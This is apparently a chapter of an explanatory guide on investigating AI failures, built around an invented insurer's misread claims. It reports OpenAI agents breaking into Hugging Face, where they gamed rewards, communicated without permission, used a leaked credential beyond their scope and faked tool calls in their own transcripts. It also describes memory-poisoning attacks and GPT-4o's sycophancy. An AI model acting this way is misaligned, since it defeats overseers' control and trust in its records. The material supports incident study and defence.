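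Both accounts are unusually specific, but Anthropic wrote them about itself, and the April one gives no figure for how many users each change affected. The September case is more worrying for a deployer like the insurer, because its error rate could have risen without it changing anything, and its own list of changes would not have helped explain why.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

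When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, investigators had plenty of evidence that something had gone wrong, but they had far more records than anyone could read.

OpenAI was slow to learn that its own agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July led it to Hugging Face users' credentials, and it asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI made the connection. Investigators then worked backwards to May. It helped that on 5 July, during an earlier incident, responders had preserved a compromised server's storage before rebuilding it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

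OpenAI reviewed the agents' actions, final outputs and chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four behaviours that contributed to the incident: the agents cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The evidence for persistence is fairly strong. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

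The explanation of where the cheating came from is weaker. OpenAI found that similar behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and says this "may have contributed". Testing that would mean training another model without the rewarded cheating and comparing the two, which would be expensive. OpenAI did run a cheaper comparison and found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. The software and prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

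OpenAI says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring for the investigation using knowledge of what the agents did. If the current monitors include those improvements, they would naturally do well on this incident, but the next one may look different.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a separate investigation by three outsiders. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, with Greenblatt contracted from Redwood Research. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

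OpenAI had assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which was bound to make agents look more involved in the attack than they were. The investigators noted that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack. To check what was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The insurer could do the same check by picking 100 decline letters at random and looking for the stored run behind each.

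Some of the records were unreliable because the agents had tampered with them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, which showed a different command from the one the agent ran. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious. They saw no successful deletion of messages but couldn't rule it out, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system holding it. An organisation that lets agents write to their own logs may have the same doubt about any incident.

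The outside investigators also couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant the investigators had to rely mostly on what the agents had already done and written.

Even so, they concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers, which the agents could already generate. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. The motive affects the repair, because hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't stop agents that can already generate them.

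The agreed scope didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the report says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. The investigators acknowledge that they considered how their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and say they stand by their findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents. An investigator who wanted to repeat the test would need to ask for that prompt early on.

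### Finding the step that failed

The insurer's workflow has only a few steps, so an engineer can read them all. An agent may take hundreds, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls tracing such runs by hand prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. Researchers are therefore trying to automate the work, which they call failure attribution.

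Much of this research began with Who&When, a benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent AI systems. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual measures. Agent accuracy is how often a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it names the exact step. Step accuracy is harder to achieve, since if five agents take equal turns in a 50-step run, a random guess finds the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 2% of the time.

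Who&When tested three ways of using a model to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing which half contains the mistake. None worked well. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a review of the field, even frontier models were very poor at locating the exact step.

Later methods give the model a more structured procedure. AgentRx, which the same review describes, has a model write rules that a correct run should obey, checks each step against them, and gives the list of violations to another model to judge. *FALAT* (2026) traces which steps depended on which others, then checks the steps around the one it first suspects. It reports consistently higher accuracy than earlier methods on Who&When in identifying both the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The earlier accuracy was poor, however,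 so the method may still often point an engineer to the wrong agent or step.

The labels are also a problem, because experts can disagree about which step was decisive. *FALAT* defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have rescued the result, but several steps may fit that definition. The insurer's customer would have been saved either by reading 04/05 correctly or by comparing the date with her booking two steps later. The usual convention is to blame the earliest such step, which is a reasonable way to score a benchmark, but a later step may be easier to fix.

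A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this ambiguity by using deliberately created failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting one controlled error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the decisive step is known. However, an inserted error may be easier to find than one a model makes by itself, particularly when a real failure builds up from several small misjudgements.

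An investigator can test whether a step contributed to a failure by rerunning the workflow with and without a correction to that step. Suppose an attribution tool flags step 12 of a failed run. The investigator corrects that step and runs the rest 20 times, then does the same without the correction. If 18 corrected runs succeed and only three uncorrected ones do, step 12 matters, even if other things were also wrong. If 11 corrected runs and nine uncorrected ones succeed, the tool has probably flagged the wrong step. Before any rerun, the investigator needs to switch off tools that can pay customers or send letters.

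### Can the model explain its own mistake?

If the insurer asks the model why it declined the claim, the answer is a new output. The model normally has no memory of the earlier run beyond what the insurer gives it, so it reads the record and writes a plausible reason, as a different model could. The answer will probably be fluent and may be right, but if the insurer asks ten times, it may get several different reasons.

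The caching bug in Claude Code, for example, deleted the reasoning behind earlier edits. If a user had asked Claude to explain one of those edits, it would have had to infer its motive from the edit itself. In another case, Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that his database could not be recovered.

Reasoning recorded at the time is better evidence because it can't be influenced by the later knowledge that something went wrong, and it often contains facts that the actions alone don't reveal. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that using a leaked credential was "potentially outside intended scope" and then discussed going ahead. This is strong evidence that the agent's reasoning included the objection, so ignorance alone wouldn't explain what happened. It doesn't prove that the written reasons fully explain what the agent did next, and an agent that expects someone to grade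 its transcript also has a reason to write for the grader.

Using a model to interpret the record introduces its own errors. METR's investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as an innocent one. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific instance of this. They also say they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI help.

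A model's explanation is a useful lead if somebody tests it. If the model says it declined a claim because the receipt was illegible, the insurer can substitute a clear copy and rerun the claim 30 times. If the declines continue at the same rate, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Changing the date to "4 May" and running the claim another 30 times would test the rival explanation that the date caused the declines.

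### Blame-free reviews

Some of the evidence is known only to the people involved. The employee who edited the insurer's prompt knows what she was trying to achieve, which tests she skipped and who was pressing her to finish. If she expects to lose her job, she has a strong reason to say little. In a blame-free review, often called a blameless postmortem, the organisation promises not to punish honest mistakes that come out in the investigation. Reviewers then ask why the edit seemed reasonable to her and why nothing stopped it.

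There are practical as well as humane reasons not to blame individuals. "An employee made a mistake" is an unhelpful finding, because the next employee can make the same mistake. Both Anthropic postmortems attribute the faults to changes and gaps in testing without saying who made the changes, and a reader can still learn what failed and what Anthropic intends to do about it.

One objection to this style is that it can hide responsibility, especially that of managers, and OpenAI's technical report shows how. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents began the activity that led to Hugging Face, responders traced an alert to the same kind of test and found that agents were using a server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for detection and response later failed to see the significance of the message board,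 although an internal team had noticed such activity in late May. It concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

That account gives roles and dates, which is more than many companies would publish. Neither the blog post nor the report's account of these early warnings explains what rule the on-call staff applied, whether they had authority to stop the run, or why the May observation never reached the people who needed it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those processes. The outside investigators couldn't answer these questions because OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their investigation. The name of whoever was on call that day would add almost nothing, but it could be quite useful to know who designed the escalation process and what they knew about its weaknesses.

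A blame-free review can leave out a junior employee's name, but it must record which role made each decision, what information that person had, and who had the authority to decide otherwise. Protection from blame should cover honest errors but not falsified records or deliberate rule-breaking, which belong in a separate disciplinary process. It should also not cover the organisation, because an insurer that wrongly declines a customer's claim owes her the money whether or not any employee was at fault.

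The wording of the insurer's review will show whether it explains the failure without accusing anyone of bad intentions. "The prompt change was insufficiently tested" protects everyone involved but doesn't explain why the testing was inadequate. "The claims manager approved the change in ten minutes, using a test set with no ambiguous dates, because the team had a Monday deadline" gives the reasons without alleging bad intentions, and it gives investigators cause to ask who set the deadline.

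## What should be recorded, and for how long?

The insurer can trace the misread dates to Monday's edit only if it was already recording which version of the prompt it used for each claim. It has to choose what to store before it knows what will go wrong. Much of the information that would help an investigator is personal or medical, and privacy law prohibits the insurer from keeping it longer than needed.

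### A decision record

A good record lets someone new to the claim decide it again and see how the workflow reached its answer. This is an invented record for the customer whose travel date the workflow misread.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and time | Claim 48213, Monday 11 May 2026, 09:40 |
| Input | Web form with the start date typed as "04/05"; links to a $640 receipt and a doctor's note |
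| Retrieved documents | Policy wording, version 12, clause 3.1 (covers trips that start on or after 1 May); the workflow did not fetch the booking |
| Model | Requested: "latest"; answered: the version dated 2 April 2026 |
| Prompt | Version 31, live since 08:55 that day |
| Threshold | Version 7: send to a handler if the chance of error is above 6% or the claim is above $2,000 |
| Tools | Letter tool 1.8, payment tool 2.3 |
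| Output | "Trip started 5 April, before cover began. Decline." |
| Score | 97% confidence, which past claims convert to a 3% chance of error |
| Action | The letter tool sent a decline at 09:41 |
| Reviewer's decision | A second handler overturned the decline on 15 May |
| Reviewer's reason | Code: date misread. The booking shows that the trip started on 4 May |

The workflow's software writes the first ten rows as it runs, and the last two come from the customer's appeal.

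The input row has to keep "04/05" exactly as she typed it. If the insurer stored only the model's reading, 5 April, the decline would look correct to anyone who checked it later. Recording that the workflow never fetched the booking also helps, because it points to a check the insurer could add.

The record gives the prompt's version number instead of its full text, so the insurer must keep the text of every version separately. With each version it can store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. Altering even one character of the text changes the code, so an investigator can use it to confirm that version 31 still reads as it did on 11 May.

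Reviewers should choose a reason from a short list as well as explaining it in a sentence. If 36 of a month's 60 overturned declines have the code "date misread", the pattern is visible in seconds, whereas with free text alone somebody would have to read all 60 explanations to find it.

### Do shared trace formats help?

Software companies have been trying to agree on common names for these fields, so that tools from different suppliers can read the same trace. The main effort is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data software reports about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* divides a trace into spans, each covering one operation such as a model call or a tool call. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response, and fields for the randomness setting, the documents retrieved and the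 tools called.

OpenTelemetry's default settings would be a poor basis for an appeal. They leave out the system prompt, the input and the output, because these are often large and sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. An insurer using the defaults could learn which model handled claim 48213 and how much text it produced, but not what the model read or answered. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace.

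Many monitoring systems save money by keeping only a sample of traces, which is fine for measuring speed. If the insurer kept one trace in ten, though, it would have no trace for about nine in ten appeals. Where software uploads content to separate storage, OpenTelemetry advises doing so even for traces left out of the sample.

The standard fields for a model call don't include a prompt version, an escalation threshold or a reviewer's decision, so the insurer has to add them. The standard fields also keep changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, one version replaced the field for the AI system with a field for the provider, and later versions added retrieval and changed how traces describe agents. A search that uses only the old name would miss the newer records. OpenTelemetry moved its work on these fields to a separate repository in June 2026 (*Generative AI semantic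 conventions*). Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. The format is useful now, but the insurer should save its version number with each trace and keep its own list of what the fields mean.

### Four stores

The insurer shouldn't put everything in one database, because the people who need an incident's timeline mostly don't need anyone's medical history.

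| Store | What it holds | Who can write | Who can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run traces | What the workflow received, did and returned | Only logging software that the AI agent can't control | Engineers; opening a customer's documents requires a recorded reason |
| Appeal files | The customer's objection, new evidence, the decision and the reason | The customer and the appeals staff | The customer, the appeals staff and any outside body |
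| Incident register | The timeline, the claim numbers affected, the actions taken and who ordered them | Anyone can open an entry; the incident lead edits and closes it | All staff, since it contains no names or medical details |
| Working notes | Observations about a customer or a recurring problem | Handlers; an AI agent can only propose a note | Handlers, and the agent once a handler has approved the note |

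The claim number connects the four stores. Traces should be append-only and stored where the agent can't access them, because OpenAI's agents faked some of the tool calls in their own transcripts.

Working notes need the most care because they are informal. A handler who writes "difficult, probably exaggerating" about a customer may influence every colleague who opens her next claim. Under EU law, she can generally ask for a copy of her personal data, including notes like this one, so handlers should record facts they would be willing to show her.

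### Notes that an AI agent reads back

Some AI agents write notes after one task and read them before the next. Developers call this memory, and it can save an agent from rediscovering the same fact every day. It also lets a mistake in one case influence later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes the process in a form equivalent to

*memory after task t* = *update*(*memory after task t* − 1, *record of task t*).

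Before each task, the agent retrieves whatever seems relevant from its memory of earlier tasks. A false note from the first task can therefore influence the tenth, and the agent may then write a new note based on what it did in the tenth.

Suppose the insurer's agent notes that the customer "claimed for a trip before her cover began". The insurer restores the old prompt and pays her, but the note remains. The next year, the agent reads it and treats her new claim as suspect. A note can also become wrong without anyone making a mistake, for example when an airline changes its receipts.

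Someone can also plant a false note deliberately. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to save an invented fact about its user. The attacks succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These rates measure how often the assistant stored the false memory, not how often the memory later caused harm. A false memory can stay dormant and then affect several later conversations.

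An attacker can do this without breaking into the insurer's systems. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises some earlier attacks as impractical because they required direct access to the memory or to the user's account. It studies false information that an agent receives through its tools and saves during its normal work. A forged receipt with hidden text could reach a claims agent in a similar way.

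Checking each note as the agent saves it probably isn't enough. *MemPoison* (2026) tested several model families and found that these checks were much less effective against attacks more complicated than a directly false entry, such as false information that takes effect only in a certain context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also finds that existing defences against hidden instructions only partly protect memory. These studies concern deliberate attacks. Mistaken or old notes are probably a more common problem for an insurer, but there is much less evidence about them.

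Every note that an agent can read back should have an author, a source, an expiry date and a way to delete it. For example, a handler might write that one airline's receipts no longer show a booking number, cite the airline's email of 3 March, and set the note to expire on 3 June. If the email turns out to be fake, the insurer can search for every note based on it. If nobody notices, the expiry date limits the damage. If the airline appears in 3% of claims, the agent could read the bad note when handling about 300 claims a month, or about 900 before the note expires.

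Deleting a note may not remove its content, because some memory systems merge several notes into one summary. The system therefore has to track which notes went into each summary. The trace should also list the notes the agent read in each run. Without that list, the insurer could delete a bad note but couldn't find the claims it had affected.

Some facts shouldn't be in memory. The policy database should determine whether a customer is insured, and a note such as "this customer is pre-approved" should have no effect on a payment.

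### When the supplier doesn't identify the version

The record for claim 48213 shows that the insurer asked for the "latest" model and received the version dated 2 April. If the provider returned only the model's general name, or altered the model without changing its name, the insurer couldn't tell whether a rise in errors came from the model or from a change in the claims. It might also have no earlier version to return to, and its old test results might describe a model that no longer exists.

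The repair would also take more work, as it does when the prompt version is missing. If a faulty model version ran for two days of the month but the insurer couldn't tell which two, handlers would have to check all 2,000 declines (400 hours) instead of about 133 (27 hours).

The insurer can partly protect itself by requesting a dated version where the provider offers one. It can also run the same 200 old claims every night and store the results. A jump from 8 errors to 20 would date a change to within a day, although a rise from 8 to 10 could easily be chance. An exact version name doesn't reveal every change. The faults that Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 were in the systems that ran its models, so the version names probably stayed the same. The insurer should also save the provider's identifier for each response, which might let the provider look up how it handled the request.

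The bill that the Colorado General Assembly passed requires developers to tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. These include changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect the results in a way that matters for the intended use. But the duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured or sold the system to influence decisions the bill covers. A company that builds its own workflow on a general-purpose model may therefore get no notice.

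### How long must records last?

Under the EU's AI Act, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life (Article 12). Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26(6) respectively). Banks and other financial institutions that EU financial law regulates keep these logs with their financial records. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

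The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric identification systems. For hiring or credit scoring, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't specifically require the prompt version or the retrieved documents. A company could therefore keep its logs for the full six months and still be unable to reopen a decision.

Colorado requires deployers to keep records showing compliance for at least three years after each decision. These records "may include" version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of significant corrective changes. The wording is firmer for developers, whose records "include" version identifiers, changelogs and update notices. The travel insurer is probably exempt from these requirements in its insurance business, as it is from Colorado's review rights, but a lender isn't.

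The GDPR, by contrast, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose, and to delete or anonymise it when that purpose ends. People can also ask for their data to be erased, though an organisation can refuse while it needs the data for a legal duty or a legal claim. The AI Act leaves these rules in force, so its six-month minimum doesn't entitle a company to keep every doctor's note for that long.

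The insurer can base how long it keeps logs on how long a dispute might take. Suppose a customer has six months to appeal, the insurer answers within two weeks, the customer then has six months to go to an outside body, and that body takes three months. The whole process can take 15 and a half months, so a log deleted after six months would be gone before many disputes ended.

The insurer doesn't have to keep every field that long. Prompts, thresholds and changelogs should contain no personal data, so the insurer can keep them for as long as they might be useful. The date as typed, the date as read, the version numbers and the outcome identify the affected claims and disclose fairly little. The doctor's note is much more sensitive. The insurer should store it only in the claim file and put a reference to it in the trace, so that there is only one copy to delete. The drawback of deleting the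 note is that if someone discovers a fault two years later, the insurer may be able to find the affected customers but have to ask them for their documents again.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A lawsuit can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI's deletion of some ChatGPT output logs came up in court in January 2025. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide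 Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes her orders as an attempt to balance openness about AI systems against data privacy.

The order ended by agreement under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats stopped from 26 September. It still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) objects that the newspaper was still demanding user data from April to September of that year.

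Stored logs can also become evidence. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

OpenAI says the preservation order covered content sent through its programming interface as well as consumer chats. A business that sent customers' documents to OpenAI that summer and then deleted its own copies couldn't assume the documents were gone, unless OpenAI had never stored them. So the insurer should find out what its provider keeps before promising customers a deletion date.

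It also needs a way to suspend deletion for particular records. If customers sue over the misread dates, the insurer can preserve the 1,000 decisions from those three days in a restricted store and keep deleting the rest on schedule. A court may order it to preserve more, but the insurer will have a better case for a narrow order if it can show which records the fault could have affected.

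## How should prompts, thresholds and models be changed?

The insurer stopped the wrong declines by restoring version 30 of its prompt, but that version still has the problem version 31 was meant to solve. The insurer therefore needs a version 32 that solves it without misreading dates. Anyone can edit a prompt in a minute, which makes it tempting to skip the checks that a change to the payment software would get.

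### Why one line needs so much care

A line in a prompt goes to the model with every claim, and the model may apply it to work its writer didn't consider. For example, Anthropic's 2026 limit on the length of Claude's replies lowered Claude's score on one quality test by 3%.

Sensible additions to a prompt can make a model perform worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested different prompts on two small open models, using three kinds of task with 30 test cases for each. Adding generic rules cut one model's score from 26 to 9 on a task that involved answering from supplied documents and citing them. But firmer instructions about the form of the output improved both models' scores at extracting data. The insurer's model does both kinds of work, so a line that helps it fill in dates could make it worse at applying policy clauses. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and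 Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) also links added phrases such as "make sure to" with lower scores on maths problems, though much of that effect came from one dataset.

People often edit a prompt because they have just seen it fail. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this kind of edit with a small model that answered 143 of 180 questions correctly using a three-line prompt. The model saw one of its mistakes with the correct answer, then rewrote the prompt. On average, the 27 usable rewrites fixed about 10 of its 37 mistakes (28%) and broke about 44 of its 143 correct answers (31%). More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because of their form, and some of these ran past the length limit after the rewrite had altered a line about length and format. In a second study, the rewrites couldn't change that line, and accuracy on new questions fell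 by at most one percentage point. A careful person would probably do less damage than a small model, but the insurer can still keep its output format in a part of the prompt that ordinary edits can't change.

Small edits aren't reliably safer. When the edit was confined to one part of the prompt, the share of correct answers lost fell by 0.6 points for one of He's models but rose by 2.4 points for another. Changing only the spacing moved the second model's accuracy by between −1.7 and +4.2 points. A two-point improvement after an edit may therefore have nothing to do with what the new line means.

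Software teams have often handled prompts casually. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Developers had saved 931 notes with their changes, but only 204 mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". The researchers confirmed 15 changes that introduced a contradiction or a broken structure. One prompt asked for chapters that were "not short" and later added "Keep it short!". The researchers also tried to check whether documented changes had worked, but only seven of 101 projects had tests or examples they could run. The change worked as intended in four of the seven, had no effect in two and did something unintended in one. Companies may be more careful with their private code, and practice may have improved since 2024.

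### From request to release

The normal procedure for version 32 starts with a written request that gives the fault, the evidence, the proposed wording and what should stay the same. The request might read, "Version 31 read ambiguous dates month first and wrongly declined about 200 claims. The new line tells the model to mark such dates as unclear, so that a handler decides. Other declines should not change." Testers can then check that other declines are unchanged as well as that the fault is fixed.

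A draft prompt gets its own version number before anyone tests it. Otherwise, someone may correct a word after the test and release an untested prompt.

A second person then reads the whole prompt, because a new line can contradict an old one far from it. She should also check how the change will affect the rest of the workflow. For example, if customers type dates as numbers, 132 of the 365 dates in a year can be read two ways. Sending every unclear date to a handler could add about 3,600 reviews a month, or 720 hours of work, for a team with no spare time. Having software try both readings first would send handlers far fewer claims.

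The insurer then runs regression tests on past cases. If the draft passes, it decides 5% of live claims, about 17 a day, while version 30 decides the rest. The insurer should assign each customer, rather than each claim, to a version so that someone who claims twice in a week is treated consistently. Handlers should check all of the draft's declines, about three a day, before the letters go out. This takes 40 minutes a day and protects the customers in the trial.

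A watch period follows the full release. The insurer normally declines about 67 of its 333 daily claims, and chance alone rarely pushes that above 90, so 100 declines in a day would justify a rollback even before anyone knows the cause. Appeals arrive later, so the watch period should last more than a week. The release record should name the version to restore, the person who can restore it and the preset figures that trigger a rollback.

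### What belongs in the regression tests?

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of test cases, covering the main tasks and past failures, whenever the model, prompt, document search or documents change substantially. Answers may vary in wording, but new factual errors or leaks of private data count as failures. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a set that runs on every change. The claim with the date 04/05 should stay in the insurer's set permanently.

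In ordinary software, one failed test usually means a fault. But Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASPER* that a new version of an AI system can be better overall and still fail a case that it used to get right. The overall score can also hide a serious problem. If a test set of 780 claims includes 50 with handwritten receipts, and the number of those that the model gets right falls from 45 to 35, the overall score drops by only 1.3 percentage points. Muse and colleagues therefore judge groups of similar cases. Their method also predicts which groups a change is most likely to harm, and in tests on software repair, ordering the groups by this prediction worked better than ordering them at random.

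However, checking many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The insurer should retest a flagged group on new claims before rejecting the change.

The correct answers in the test set have to come from people who checked the original documents. If the insurer saved version 31's decisions as the expected results, any prompt that corrected the misread dates would fail the tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found this problem in program code. The researchers inserted 60,780 faults into 145 code changes and had language models write tests for the resulting code. The tests encoded 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults as expected behavior, consistently more than they revealed.

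Passing a regression test doesn't guarantee that an edited prompt will work well. In one study, the benefit of screening edits this way varied between settings. If an insurer keeps rewording a prompt until it passes, the prompt may also end up fitted to the claims in the test, so the insurer should hold back some claims for a final check.

### How much data does a test need?

Suppose version 32 would raise the error rate from 4% to 6%, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of noticing at the usual 5% significance level. The formula for comparing two prompts on separate claims gives

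7.84 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860 claims per version.

An even split between the old and new versions takes 3,720 claims, or about 11 days of the insurer's traffic. In a trial on 5% of traffic, the new version needs about 1,150 claims instead of 1,860, because the group on the old version is much larger. At 17 claims a day, that still takes more than two months.

The insurer also has to find out which decisions were wrong. Having handlers decide all 3,720 claims again would take 744 hours, a month's work for five people. A small live trial is a poor way to detect a modest rise in errors, but it is good at catching widespread faults. If a fault affects 20% of claims, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the first day's 17 claims will show it.

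Running both versions on the same past claims usually needs much less data. A claim that both versions get right, or both get wrong, gives no information about which is better. Only the claims on which they differ matter. If the new version breaks a share *b* of all claims and repairs a share *c*, the number needed is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)².

Suppose the new version gets 3% of claims wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 1% that the old one got wrong, so the error rate again rises by two points. The insurer needs about 780 claims, each run through both versions, instead of 3,720 separate ones. It would need about 1,870 if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, but versions of the same workflow tend to make mistakes on the same claims.

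Handlers need 156 hours to establish the right answers for 780 claims, but the insurer can reuse those answers for the next change. The answers go out of date when the policy changes. Past claims can't show how well a new prompt works on a form or a type of fraud that appeared last week, so the live trial is still necessary.

### Emergency changes

The insurer can't wait for a full trial while wrong letters are going out. An emergency path should skip the trial but keep the steps that take minutes: a second person's agreement (by phone if necessary), a version number, a one-sentence reason and a run through the 50 most important test cases.

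Restoring an old version of a prompt is usually safer than adding a new instruction. An engineer working at midnight might add "read all dates day first", which would correct the reading of 04/05 for customers in Europe but cause the system to misread it for those in the United States.

The full review should follow within, say, three working days. Reviewers should run the complete tests, reread the whole prompt and decide whether to keep, replace or remove the emergency change. If the review isn't finished by then, the affected claims should go to handlers. A manager should also count how often staff use the emergency route. If a third of all changes are emergencies, the normal route is probably too slow.

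### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI made an emergency change in April 2025. It had released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory and newer data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term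 feedback.

Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results, and the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. OpenAI released the new version because of the good test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

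The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, the company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It was adding tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Willison (2025) had found the company's first explanation thin, but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage. The second explanation gives no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

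An insurer could easily make the same mistake if it chose between versions of its system by asking customers to rate its letters. Customers like being paid, so the top-rated version might be the one that approves every claim. The insurer should also test the exact combination of changes it plans to release, since three changes that are harmless separately may cause harm together.

### The edits to Grok's prompt

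OpenAI followed its procedure when it overrode a warning. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, someone bypassed the procedure at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 and changed the prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on X. Grok then began raising "white genocide" in answer to unrelated questions.

xAI restored the earlier prompt and published an explanation on 16 May. According to IT-Online, it blamed an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompts, but whoever made the edit had circumvented it. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that xAI didn't disclose who that was. Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the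 company attributed this to the same edit.

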